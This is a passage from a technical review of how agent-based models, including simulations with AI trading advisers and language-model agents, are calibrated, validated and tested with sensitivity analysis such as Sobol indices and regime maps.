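The effect on accuracy was less clear. No surrogate improved it significantly on average. The best combination of surrogate, search algorithm and distance measure had an error 20% lower than the best search without a surrogate in the Brock–Hommes market, and 64% lower in a model of economic growth. But these were the best of 40 combinations, each tried only five times, and they differed between the two models.

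Surrogates are least reliable where a small change in a parameter causes a sudden jump in the result. Norton, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations*, warn that many statistical surrogates assume smooth behaviour and may fail at tipping points. In the evenly spaced stop-loss market, a 1% shock causes one sale if *k* = 0.9 and ten if *k* = 1.1. A surrogate that used a straight line between these two results would predict about five sales at *k* = 0.99, but the correct number is one. Habtemariam and Lee cite earlier work that reduced this problem by adding simulation runs where the surrogate's predictions were most uncertain.

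Another approach keeps the simulation but adjusts its parameters while it runs. *Agent-Based Transport Model Calibration via Online Stochastic Batch Optimization* (2026) reports calibrating a traffic model this way in a single run, whereas older methods typically need hundreds or thousands. The researchers have not yet tried it on other kinds of models.

### What can be measured for AI agents?

Researchers can directly measure AI models' market shares, the similarity of their answers and their reactions to different prompts. Kohli's model uses market shares from chatbot use, but a model of financial advisers needs each provider's share of the money under management, which could be very different. Kohli had no data on how AI advisers trade at scale, so the advisers' selling rules and trading speed remain assumptions.

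Indirect calibration cannot fill this gap yet, because it requires a record of outcomes to match. It would also require a lot of computation if the simulated agents were language models. A market with ten such traders and 100 rounds takes 1,000 calls to a language model per run, so the 10,000 runs that Dyer and colleagues used for their neural method would take ten million calls. Researchers can reduce the computation by measuring the AI models' responses once and replacing them with a simple equation, as Kohli did with the similarity of their views. The simulation then includes only the features of the AI models that the equation captures.

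Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and correct its output. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) does this for AI agents that stand in for a product's human users. An A/B test shows two versions of a product to different users and compares how they behave. The researchers first simulated the period before each test, when the real behaviour was known, and fitted a formula that converts the agents' answers into the real ones. They then applied the formula to the simulated test, which brought the estimated effects much closer to the historical results.

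This correction makes sense only when the agents represent people. In a study of how AI agents themselves will behave, adjusting their answers to match human data would remove the behaviour being studied. A modeller could instead fit the correction to records of real AI traders once they exist, but a correction fitted in a calm market might not hold in a crash.

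## If a model matches the data, is it right?

A model that matches the data is not necessarily right. Two models with different behaviour rules can match the same data and still lead to conflicting conclusions about how to prevent the next crash. Calibration can produce a match even when the rules are wrong, so researchers need tests that a wrong model would probably fail.

### Checking the program and checking the model

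Verification means checking that a program does what its designer intended. Validation means testing whether the model represents its target well enough for a stated use. A model can pass verification and fail validation, for example if the program carries out a stop-loss rule perfectly but no real trader follows that rule.

Even verification is harder than it sounds. The Artificial Anasazi model simulates farming households in Long House Valley, in the American Southwest, from AD 800 until the population collapsed around 1350. Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* and found that the published description had households using up their maize monthly, but the code ran in yearly steps.

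Rebuilding a model can also overturn its results. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, rebuilt Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms evolve and could get the opposite results by running it for longer, slightly changing some parameters or replacing arbitrary assumptions. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, wrote two independent versions of another published model. Because the versions agreed, Edmonds and Hales could be confident that the weaknesses they found lay in the original and not in their own code. Such work is rare, and according to Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, most agent-based models apart from a few classics had never been replicated by anyone but the original developer.

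Language models make verification harder still. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that conventional code executes a rule, whereas a language model interprets a description of it. In Schelling's segregation model, for example, code counts an agent's neighbours correctly every time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) has language models of different sizes do the counting, so it has to test both how reliably they count and how the whole simulation behaves.

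Validation takes several forms. The terms in brackets follow Yu, Guo and Luk (2024), in *Robust Time Series Causal Discovery for Agent-Based Model Validation*.

| What the researcher checks | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare rules and parameter values with direct evidence | A survey of landlords for the Bank of England's housing model |
| Reproduced outputs (replicative validity) | Compare results with data already in hand | Eight price statistics for the Bank's currency model |
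| Predictions (predictive validity) | Compare results with data the modeller did not use | The Oxford forecast of Britain's 2020 lockdown |
| Processes (structural validity) | Ask whether the model reaches its results in the same way as the real system | Causal matching |
| Independent rebuilding | Compare programs that different people wrote | Artificial Anasazi |

Predicting new data is a harder test than matching past data, but accurate predictions don't show that the agents are right. A simple autoregression, which has no agents, forecast Austria's GDP about as well as the model with one agent per inhabitant. Regulators need structural validity most, because they have to know how the system would respond to the changes they want to make.

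Causal matching tries to test whether a model that matches the data is right. In a method by Guerini and Moneta, researchers estimate which variables drive which others in the simulated data and in the real data, then compare the results. Yu and colleagues warn that these estimates are sensitive to noise and can differ between parts of the same data set. Because the method compares time series such as prices or output, models with different behaviour rules could still pass equally well.

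### Why stylised facts are a weak test

Modellers of financial markets often check their results against stylised facts, which are statistical regularities found in many real markets. Cramer and Trimborn (2019), in *Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling*, measured the two best-known ones, fat tails and volatility clustering, in share indices. Fat tails are the unusual frequency of extreme returns, and volatility clustering is the tendency of large price moves, up or down, to follow other large moves. For the S&P 500 index of US shares between 2008 and 2018, the correlation between returns ten trading days apart was only 0.04. The correlation between the sizes of those returns, ignoring their direction, was 0.33, and it was still 0.14 for returns 100 days apart.

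Many market models reproduce both facts, but for different reasons. In Thurner and colleagues' market, forced sales by indebted funds cause the fat tails, whereas in earlier models trend-following traders cause them. Limiting borrowing would calm Thurner and colleagues' market but do nothing in the earlier models if the trend followers trade with their own money. Cramer and Trimborn therefore credit such models with identifying conditions sufficient to produce stylised facts, which is a much weaker claim than identifying their cause.

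The targets are also easy to hit. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and rises as extreme returns become more common. From 1980 to 2018 it was 26.8 for the S&P 500 and 6.4 for the German DAX index, but from 1998 to 2018 it was 8.1 and 4.1. The S&P 500 figure probably dropped so far because the shorter period leaves out the crash of October 1987. A simulated market could have almost any excess kurtosis between 4 and 27 and still resemble a real one.

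The tail exponent γ, which is lower when large price moves are more common, is not much more precise. Between 2008 and 2018 it was 2.3 for the S&P 500 and 3.3 for the DAX. In Thurner and colleagues' market, γ is within that range at leverage limits of both 7.5 and 10, although the higher limit nearly doubles the forced sales after a given price fall.

Stylised facts are more useful for rejecting models than for confirming them. For example, Thurner and colleagues' market model lacks fat tails when borrowing is removed, so that version cannot explain crashes. A match can be worthless if the modeller built the facts into the model. Kohli's model of AI wealth advisers starts from blocks of real historical returns, so its prices would have fat tails and clustered volatility even if the advisers never traded.

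### Two markets with the same crash

Equifinality means that different rules or parameter values produce the same observed outcome. Two versions of the stop-loss market show why this matters for policy. Both have ten agents, and each sale lowers the price by 1% of its original level (*k* = 1).

In the first market, the original version, the agents have separate limits from 1% to 10%, and a 1% shock makes them sell one after another. In the second, one shared AI model signals all ten agents to sell when the loss reaches 1%, so they sell at once. The loss ends at 11% in both markets.

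The two markets also produce the same loss after every other shock. If the shock is smaller than 1%, nobody sells. If it is 1% or more, all ten agents sell, which adds 10 percentage points to the loss. A regulator who knows only the shock and the final loss on each day could collect data from a thousand more days like this without learning which market is the real one.

The difference appears when the regulator changes something:

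| | Separate limits | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after a 1% shock | 11% | 11% |
| Loss after a 3% shock | 13% | 13% |
| 1% shock, one agent's limit raised from 2% to 2.1% | 2% | 11% |
| 1% shock, agents split between two AI models | 11% | 6% |

When each agent follows its own limit, the first sale brings the loss to exactly 2%. If the second agent instead waits for a 2.1% loss, the selling stops after that first sale. The same change has no effect in the other market, where agents ignore their own limits.

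Splitting the agents between two AI models has the opposite effect. Suppose five of them switch to a second model that signals a sale at a loss of 8%. The five still using the first model sell, and the loss reaches 6%, which is too small to trigger the second model's signal. If the second model's threshold were 6% or lower, its agents would sell too, so diversity helps only if the models differ enough. In the market with separate limits, the split changes nothing, because any AI model would apply the limit each client chose.

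### Requiring several patterns at once

The main response to equifinality comes from ecology. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) proposed a general strategy of requiring a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once, preferably at different levels, such as individuals, groups and the whole system. A wrong rule may match one pattern by luck, but it is less likely to match them all. A rule with a 30% chance of matching each of four independent patterns would have less than a 1% chance of matching all four.

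Patterns in real data are seldom independent. Matching fat tails in daily returns is nearly the same test as matching them in weekly returns, so the second match adds little evidence. Matching patterns at different levels usually adds more, because a rule adjusted to fit the total doesn't automatically fit the individuals.

In the stop-loss market, one more pattern would be enough to tell whether the agents had separate limits or followed a shared signal. Records of individual trades would show whether they sold in sequence or together. Final losses would also help if the regulator had data from days with more buyers, when each sale lowers the price less. If each sale lowers the price by only 0.9%, a 1% shock leads to a loss of 1.9% with separate limits and 10% with a shared signal.

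But pattern-oriented modelling cannot exclude a rule that agrees with the true one on every recorded pattern. If one provider's software chose the ten separate limits for its clients, the trades would look the same, on busy and quiet days, as if the clients had chosen for themselves. Yet one software update could set all ten limits to 1% overnight. Trading records from before the update would not reveal this danger, though inspecting the software might. The method also compares only the rules that somebody has thought of.

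### Searching for every rule that fits

A computer can look for the others. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, describes a procedure that starts from the outcome and works back to the rules:

1. Choose the outcome to reproduce, such as a population record.
2. List the building blocks from which a rule may consist, and the ways to combine them.
3. Generate many rules at random, run the model with each, and measure how far the result is from the target.
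4. Keep the better rules, swap parts between them, alter some parts at random, and test the new rules.
5. Stop after a set number of rounds and examine the whole family of successful rules, not only the winner.

The search covers only combinations of the chosen building blocks, so it cannot find every rule that fits. It can also rarely show that no better rule exists.

Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, tried this on the Artificial Anasazi model. In the original, a household whose plot fails moves to the nearest free one. They supplied nine factors that might have influenced the choice, including soil quality, distance and the presence of neighbours. They then ran 20 searches, each with 100 rounds of 50 rules, and scored the rules by how closely the number of households followed archaeologists' estimates.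 Several very simple rules ranked first in more than one search.

| Rule for choosing a new plot | Error scores |
|---|---|
| Nearest plot (original rule, best published fit) | 733.6 |
| Farthest plot | 728.3, 752.5 |
| A different zone of the valley | 715.5, 723.6, 730.5, 753.4 |
| Best soil | 706.3, 728.8 |
| Best rule in any search (six factors combined) | 687.1 |

Moving as far away as possible fits the record about as well as moving as little as possible. The small difference is not meaningful, because scores for the same rule vary by up to 38 points between searches. In a fairer comparison, with 100 runs per rule and slightly different parameter values in each run, choosing the best soil fitted significantly better than choosing the nearest plot. Gunaratne and Garibay conclude that soil quality mattered more to the farmers than distance. However, they tested the rules only against the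 number of households, and not against where in the valley the households lived, which is an obvious second pattern to test.

Janssen's earlier work suggests why such different rules can fit. Janssen found that the model's fit depends on two parameters that adjust how many households the land could feed. One scales all harvests, and Janssen's calibration lowered it from 1 to 0.56. A calculation that ignored the households' behaviour and set the population to the number the land could feed did nearly as well as the full model. If the land largely determined the number of households, that number reveals little about how they chose their plots. Modellers of AI agents can likewise check how much of the fit remains without the agents' decisions.

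Finding a rule that generates the outcome is therefore only a first step. Epstein, who helped found the tradition of explaining social outcomes by generating them in models, argues that a rule that fits gains only "explanatory candidacy", and that researchers need new data or experiments on individuals to choose between candidates. He explicitly rejects the view, which *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest* (2024) attributes to the tradition, that a target counts as explained once a model generates it. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* reports a similar search in a model of alcohol use that also found many alternative rules, and recommends that experts judge whether the rules make sense.

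Newer searches use language models to write the candidate rules as short programs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) does this to describe how people and AI models play a strategic game. The programs are easy to read and predict the players' moves well, but the researchers caution that they may not capture what actually causes the behaviour.

### The right total from the wrong individuals

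An experiment on cooperation provides a clear recent example of a misleading match. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. In each round, a player chose to cooperate or defect and earned money from each neighbour on a network. Two cooperators earned 7 units each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors both got nothing. The researchers labelled the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

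They first tried nine AI models on a grid of 625 players and found very different levels of cooperation. They kept Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. As among people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it hardly mattered whether the players were on a grid or an irregular network. Average cooperation on the grid was somewhat too low, at 29% compared with 37% among people.

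The individual AI agents were less lifelike. Some people cooperated often and others rarely, whereas the AI agents on the grid cooperated at much more similar rates. The table gives the standard deviation of the players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Irregular network | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours every round | 20.9 | 4.7 |
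| Irregular network, new neighbours every round | 20.9 | 8.9 |

On the irregular network, a model in which every player flips the same biased coin came closer to the full distribution of human results than the AI agents did. The AI agents seemed to succeed there because the earlier comparison used the standard deviation, which measures only how widely the rates are spread.

The AI agents also followed different rules from the human players. The researchers measured how likely a player was to cooperate, given what its neighbours had done in the previous round. After a player had cooperated, the AI agents' probabilities on the grid typically differed from the human ones by about 40 percentage points. After a player had defected, the AI agents' probabilities changed in the opposite direction to the humans' as more neighbours cooperated. Replacing 20% of the agents with players who chose at random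 reduced the gap after cooperation to about 26 points.

These errors would matter if someone used the simulation to test a policy. For example, paying some players to cooperate would work only if it changed what their neighbours did, and the AI agents respond to their neighbours in the wrong way. The good match in the total is also less impressive than it seems, because the researchers chose the AI model that did best on that measure out of nine, which is a form of calibration.

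The same problem can arise when a study is about AI agents themselves. A simulation might match the total daily trading of real AI advisers and still be wrong about how each one reacts to a loss, and those reactions would determine what happens in a crash.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, want modellers to test the simulated environment, individual decisions, interactions and totals separately. They also ask for evidence that a language model explains more than a simple rule would. Otherwise modellers risk "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulation of roads or markets lends credibility to agents that nobody has tested.

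### How well can a design fit at all?

When a model fails to match the data, the modeller may have chosen poor parameter values, or the design may be unable to do better. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, propose a way to tell the difference. They separate a model's architecture (its mechanisms and the actions open to its agents) from its configuration (the values a modeller can tune). When the agents use a language model, they count the prompts and the choice of language model as part of the architecture.

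The modeller runs the architecture with many configurations, all within ranges that independent evidence supports, and measures several errors for each. One configuration dominates another if none of its errors is larger and at least one is smaller. The configurations that no other dominates form the frontier, which shows the best available trade-offs between the errors.

In the stop-loss market, for example, if the agents share one signal, either all ten sell or none do, whatever loss triggers the signal. A single day on which six agents sold would therefore rule out that architecture, however it was tuned.

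Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to about 12,300 people leaving a stadium after a university graduation. From videos of the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies, they measured how many people were in one area over time, where they stood, and which way they walked. A conventional model sent everyone to the nearest exit after a delay. Its error in walking direction, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a right angle, stayed between 1.15 and 1.47 in all 512 configurations. Tuning could not fix this, because each person's seat determined their exit in the model.

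The researchers then let a language model choose destinations and coordinate families. In a third version, families could also meet at places such as the stage before leaving. The table shows the median change in each error across 16 matched configurations, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Change to the model | Number of people | Location | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model added | +81 people | +0.91 m | −0.31 |
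| Meeting places added as well | −276 people | −1.18 m | +0.19 |
| Both changes together | −223 people | −0.45 m | −0.13 |

Adding the language model made the simulated people's directions more realistic but worsened the other two errors. In the conventional model, people had stayed in the area longer because they were queuing at the nearest exits, whereas real people stayed to meet relatives and take photographs. The conventional model had matched part of the timing for the wrong reason, and this became apparent only when the researchers corrected the directions.

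A better frontier doesn't prove that an architecture is right, because a more flexible design can usually match more data, including data from a system that works differently. A modeller who could freely adjust ten limits could make the stop-loss market reproduce almost any number of sales after a given shock. Zhao and colleagues reduce this freedom by restricting the parameter ranges and scoring each configuration on whichever year it matched worse.

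Their evidence for the language-model versions is still thin because they tested only 16 configurations and ran each one once. They also chose the meeting places partly from the same videos they used to score the model, which probably explains some of the improvement. The researchers plan to evaluate the final version on the 2027 graduation, which will be a stricter test.

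## Which assumptions drive the result?

An agent-based model may contain dozens of assumptions, but often only a few have much effect on its main result. Modellers can find them through sensitivity analysis, which means changing the model's inputs and measuring how much the output changes. The method requires no data on real outcomes, so it works even for economies of AI agents that do not exist yet.

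Many modellers don't test how their assumptions affect the result. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, cite a survey of two journals in which 88% of papers from 2009 and 76% of those from 2010 contained no serious sensitivity analysis. Most modellers who do test their assumptions change one parameter at a time.

### Why changing one input at a time misleads

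Suppose a modeller of the stop-loss market is unsure about two inputs. The shock may be 0.5% or 1%, and each sale may lower the price by *k* = 0.9% or 1%. Each agent again has a different limit, from 1% to 10%.

| | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shock of 0.5% | Nobody sells | Nobody sells |
| Shock of 1% | One agent sells | All ten sell |

When a modeller changes one input at a time, the conclusion depends on the starting point the modeller chose. If the shock and *k* both start low, raising only the shock makes one agent sell, and raising only *k* makes none sell. Neither input seems able to cause a collapse, although raising both causes one. If both start high, lowering either one prevents the collapse, so each input seems to cause it.

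Changing one input at a time misses more combinations as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, and this method tests only 11 of them. Kohli retested the safeguards for AI wealth advisers this way, so the results do not show whether changing two assumptions together would make the safeguards fail.

Moving one parameter across its entire range is still useful because it can reveal a threshold at which the output jumps (*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, 2026).

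### Sobol indices

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Its best-known measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide the variance of the output *Y* among the inputs. The first-order index of an input *X*ᵢ is

*S*ᵢ = Var( E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] ) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the numerator, the modeller fixes *X*ᵢ at one value and averages the output over all the other inputs, repeats this for every value of *X*ᵢ, and takes the variance of those averages. The total-effect index is

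*T*ᵢ = E[ Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ) ] / Var(*Y*)

where *X*₋ᵢ stands for all inputs except *X*ᵢ. This time the modeller fixes everything else, measures how much variance *X*ᵢ still causes, and averages the result over all settings of the other inputs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, describe the first-order index as the share of the variance that an input contributes alone. The total effect is the share that would remain if every other input were known.

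In the stop-loss market, let *Y* be 1 if all ten agents sell and 0 otherwise, and let the four combinations in the table be equally likely. The average of *Y* is 1/4 and its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

- **First-order index of the shock.** With a 0.5% shock the average of *Y* is 0, and with a 1% shock it is 1/2. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the index is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3.
- **Total effect of the shock.** If *k* = 0.9, the shock makes no difference to *Y*. If *k* = 1, the shock decides the outcome and the variance is 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, so the total effect is (1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3.

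The indices for *k* are the same. The two first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the interaction, the part of the variance that arises only because the inputs act together. Both total effects include it, so they add up to more than 1.

An input with a total effect near zero can be set anywhere in its range with almost no change in the result. An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring, because knowing its value would remove much of the uncertainty in the result. If only the total effect is high, the input matters in combination with others, and a test that changes one input at a time may miss it.

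### How many runs does this take?

For a model with *Q* parameters, a common procedure is:

1. Draw *N* random settings of all the parameters (list A), then another *N* (list B).
2. For each parameter, make a copy of list A in which that parameter's values come from list B.
3. Run the model with every setting in A, B and the *Q* copies.
4. Compare the outputs. A setting in A and its counterpart in a copy differ in only one parameter, so half the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by the total variance, estimates that parameter's total effect. A setting in B and its counterpart in the copy share only that parameter, so the correlation between their outputs estimates its first-order index.

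This takes *N*(*Q* + 2) settings. *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models stratifies in-silico tumor spheroid* (Rohr and Nardini, 2025) used *N* = 512 for a tumour model with ten uncertain parameters, which required 6,144 settings. A larger design with *N*(2*Q* + 2) settings can also measure the interaction between each pair of parameters. *DEpiABS* (2026), a simulator of epidemics, used that design with *N* = 1,024, which would require 22,528 settings for ten parameters.

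The modeller then has to multiply the number of settings by the number of runs for each. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes the computation as prohibitive for large models. In the earlier example of a market with ten language-model traders, which takes 1,000 calls per run, 6,144 settings with ten runs each would take about 61 million calls. Models built from equations need much less computation. Kohli had to assume the size of five inputs, and a global analysis of those five with *N* = 512 would take 3,584 settings.

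Modellers can reduce the computation needed by screening the parameters first and studying only the influential ones in detail. In the Morris method, the modeller picks a random setting, changes each parameter once in turn, and records how much the output changes at each step, then repeats this from other random settings. With ten parameters and 20 starting points, the method requires testing 220 settings.

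This method can give some evidence of interactions, although Rohr and Nardini write that it ignores them. In the stop-loss market, raising *k* causes a complete sell-off from half of the possible starting points but not from the other half. This variation suggests that the effect of *k* may depend on another input, but it doesn't show which one. A nonlinear effect without any interaction can also produce similar variation.

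Surrogate models can also replace most of the runs, as they do in calibration. However, Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, note that there is little theory on how closely a surrogate's Sobol' indices match those of the original model.

### Separating the inputs from chance

If the modeller uses a new seed for every run, the procedure above counts random variation between runs as an effect of the parameters. For example, if seeds cause half the variance of the output, a parameter with no effect would still have an estimated total effect of about 0.5. Norton and colleagues report the same error in eFAST, another variance-based method.

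The usual remedy is to run each setting many times and analyse the average. With ten runs per setting, the false total effect in this example would drop to about 0.09. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe a way to choose the number of runs:

1. Produce 20 sets of *n* runs, all with the same parameters.
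2. Compare the sets by calculating the probability that a random run from one has a higher output than a random run from another, counting a tie as half. For identical distributions this is 0.5.
3. Increase *n* until the values stay close to 0.5, by convention between 0.44 and 0.56.

Hamis and colleagues do this only at the calibrated parameter values. Random variation can be much larger near a tipping point, so a number of runs that is sufficient at those values may be too small elsewhere.

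Averaging can also remove the effect the modeller wants to study. Hart and colleagues demonstrate this with the formula *Y* = μ + σ*W*, where *W* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If *Y* is a fund's return, μ is its average return and σ its volatility. Averaging over many draws leaves only μ, so σ gets an index of zero, however uncertain it is. But σ largely determines how bad the worst outcomes are. If μ and σ are uniformly distributed over ranges of equal width, σ accounts for 84% of the variance in the 1st percentile of the fund's return.

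A modeller interested in crashes should therefore analyse a measure of crashes, such as Kohli's bad-week loss, rather than the average outcome. Another solution, proposed by Hart and colleagues, is to calculate the indices separately for each random draw and study how they vary. In the example above, σ accounts for 20% of the variance when *W* = 0.5 and 80% when *W* = 2. Models like Kohli's are well suited to this method because runs with different settings can share the same random events.

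### Different ranges, different rankings

Sobol indices depend on how likely the modeller considers each input value. In the stop-loss market, both inputs were equally important when all their values were equally likely. If the modeller instead believes that *k* is 1 with a probability of 90%, and the shock values stay equally likely, the first-order index of the shock rises from 0.33 to 0.82 and that of *k* drops to 0.09. If the modeller is 90% sure that the shock is 1% and considers all values of *k* equally likely, the index of *k* is 0.82 and that of the shock is 0.09. If the modeller considers only values of *k* up to 0.9, no complete sell-off occurs, so the output has no variance to divide between the inputs.

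An index therefore combines an input's importance with the modeller's uncertainty about it. This is a serious problem for models of AI agents because many of the input ranges are guesses, such as Kohli's range for the client-specific share of advisers' views.

Hart and Gremaud developed a test for this problem that requires no new runs. It divides the possible settings into regions, calculates which changes in the regions' probabilities would alter an index most, and then reweights the existing runs to recalculate all the indices. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same, it does not depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. But the test cannot cover values outside the original ranges, because the modeller has no runs there.

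The standard interpretation also requires the inputs to be independent. In a real crisis, large shocks and a high price impact may well occur together. If the shock and *k* were always either both high or both low, each would have a first-order index of 1, because knowing it alone would determine the outcome, and a total effect of 0, because it would add nothing once the other was known. A modeller who looked only at total effects would wrongly discard both.

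### Rare collapses

A parameter that causes a rare disaster may contribute little to the variance. Suppose one parameter sets a market's loss at either 0% or 10%, with equal probability, and a second adds 20 percentage points to the loss in one setting out of 1,000. The second parameter accounts for less than 2% of the variance, so a modeller simplifying the model might remove it, which would also remove the crashes. A random sample of 1,000 settings also has a 37% chance of including no crash.

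Changing the output helps with the first problem. If the modeller records only whether the loss reaches 20%, the second parameter explains all the variance. Borgonovo and colleagues also use measures that compare entire distributions of outcomes rather than only their variance. Neither solution helps if the sample contains no crashes, so the modeller may have to search for settings that cause them.

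### Entering the rules as inputs

Most sensitivity analyses vary numerical parameters and leave the behaviour rules unchanged. Borgonovo and colleagues propose treating the choice of each rule as an input too, with the alternative rules as its possible values. They tested this on the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of decision-making in organisations. In the model, participants, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move around a grid at random, and a decision solves a problem only if the right combination of them meets.

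The researchers varied seven parameters and three rules, one each for participants, problems and solutions. Each rule determined whether these could enter any decision or only those that matched their rank. The researchers ran all 11,664 combinations with 100 seeds each. On average, only 10.3% of decisions solved a problem. The rule for problems had the most influence on this share, so an analysis of the parameters alone would have missed the most important input.

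The ranking partly reflects how widely each assumption was varied, as Borgonovo and colleagues point out. For example, the participants' maximum ability varied only from 8 to 10, while the rules switched between complete freedom and a strict hierarchy.

The modeller could add an alternative to separate limits in the stop-loss market. Under this second rule, the shared signal from the previous section makes all ten agents sell at a 1% loss. If the two rules are equally likely, the indices change as follows.

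| Input | First-order, separate limits only | Total effect, separate limits only | First-order, both rules | Total effect, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| *k* | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Rule | – | – | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The total effect of *k* falls by more than half, because *k* matters only if the agents have separate limits. A regulator who had planned to spend money measuring *k* might do better to find out which rule the agents follow. With AI agents, the alternatives could also include different prompts or language models.

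Some parameters exist only under certain rules. The ten separate limits, for example, have no meaning if all agents follow one signal. Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) had this problem in a simulation of French farms, described in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*. A farmer may fertilise a crop up to three times, and each application has its own date and dose. If the farmer never fertilises, there are no dates or doses to vary. Modellers often fill such gaps with default values, but Pianet and colleagues warn that this hides the influence of the choice that created the gap.

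Their alternative keeps the structure of the decisions. A machine-learning model first selects the influential inputs, and a statistical measure of dependence then ranks them and their interactions. Finally, the method corrects for how often each input is active, so that an input used in only a few settings can be compared fairly with one used in all of them.

These methods still cover only the rules the modeller lists. The modeller also has to judge how probable each rule is, and that judgment affects the indices as much as the range of a parameter does.

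### Mapping an economy's regimes

A Sobol index shows that a parameter affects a model's output, but not at which values the output changes. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore recommends also identifying the model's regimes, the regions of parameter values where it behaves in broadly the same way. In the stop-loss market, the collapse point of 10 − 9*k* percent separates two regimes, partial and complete sell-offs.

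Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, drew such maps for two simulated economies. The first, Mark I, contains firms, households and a bank. Firms adjust their prices and production to demand, and borrow if they cannot pay wages. The baseline interest rate mattered most. When it was below about 2.1%, unemployment stayed low. Above that, production collapsed and unemployment eventually rose to 100%.

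The collapse happened because expensive loans made hiring harder. In Gualdi and colleagues' version, firms borrowed less than they needed once their own interest rate passed 5%. Banks charged indebted firms more than the baseline rate, so their rate could pass 5% while the baseline was still much lower. These firms then had too little money to hire when demand was high, but could still dismiss workers when it was low.

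The researchers tested this explanation by building a simpler economy, Mark 0, with no interest rate. A firm that produces too little closes a fraction η₊ of the gap by hiring, and one that produces too much closes a fraction η₋ by firing. The ratio *R* = η₊/η₋ replaced the interest rate as the parameter that moved the economy between low and high unemployment. With no limit on firms' debts, an economy with *R* = 5/3 reached full employment, and one with *R* = 3/5 ended with nobody employed.

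Mark 0 has nine parameters besides the number of firms, but only two determine its regime. One of them is the debt limit, the ratio of debt to wages at which a firm goes bankrupt.

| Hiring compared with firing (*R*) | Debt limit | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below the critical value | Any | Collapse, with full unemployment |
| Above it | Low | Lasting unemployment, up to about 50% near the border |
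| Above it | Medium | Nearly full employment, interrupted by sudden crises |
| Above it | High | Full employment |

The crises in the third regime happen without an outside shock. Firms lose money on average, so their debts gradually approach the limit. When the first firms fail, households bear most of the cost and spend less, which pushes other firms over the limit. The survivors and the restarted firms then build up debt at about the same time, and the cycle repeats. The crises disappeared when a failing firm had at least a 19% chance of being rescued by a healthy one.

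Gualdi and colleagues recommend drawing this map before calibrating a model. A model usually has far fewer regimes than parameters, so the map shows which parameters need attention and which values lead to reasonable outcomes. A small error in a parameter has little effect deep inside a regime, but near a border it can change the model's outcome from a healthy economy to a collapsed one. A calibration that looks precise may then be useless for predicting which outcome will occur.

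A model with dozens of parameters has too many combinations of values to check them all. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* (2021) presents a search algorithm based on the finding that a model's behaviour often depends on only a few combinations of parameters. The algorithm changes the parameters along these "stiff" directions instead of sampling at random, and it saves more computing time as the number of parameters grows. In Mark 0, following the stiff directions led towards nearby borders between regimes.

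Rohr and Nardini instead started from the outputs. They grouped 54,450 simulations of tumour growth into four typical patterns, then checked which parameter values had produced each pattern. Their method identified influential parameters, with results similar to those of a Sobol analysis.

Regime maps also depend on the behaviour rules, so the researchers changed some of those rules. Letting firms adjust wages added inflation and deflation to Mark 0 but left the same four regimes. Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, considers such tests a way to judge how plausible a predicted crisis is. He also worked on the original study, and adds that Mark 0's rules are reasonable only while the economy behaves normally. Firms and central banks would not keep following them during a collapse. The map may therefore show how an economy becomes unstable, but it is a poor guide to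 what happens afterwards.

The maps also describe an economy's long-run state, which can take a very long time to reach. Just above the critical interest rate, Mark I had still not settled after 50,000 steps, or about 12,500 years if each step represents roughly a quarter of a year, as Gualdi and colleagues suggest. A regulator would need to know what happens within the next few years, when the starting conditions may matter more than the regime.

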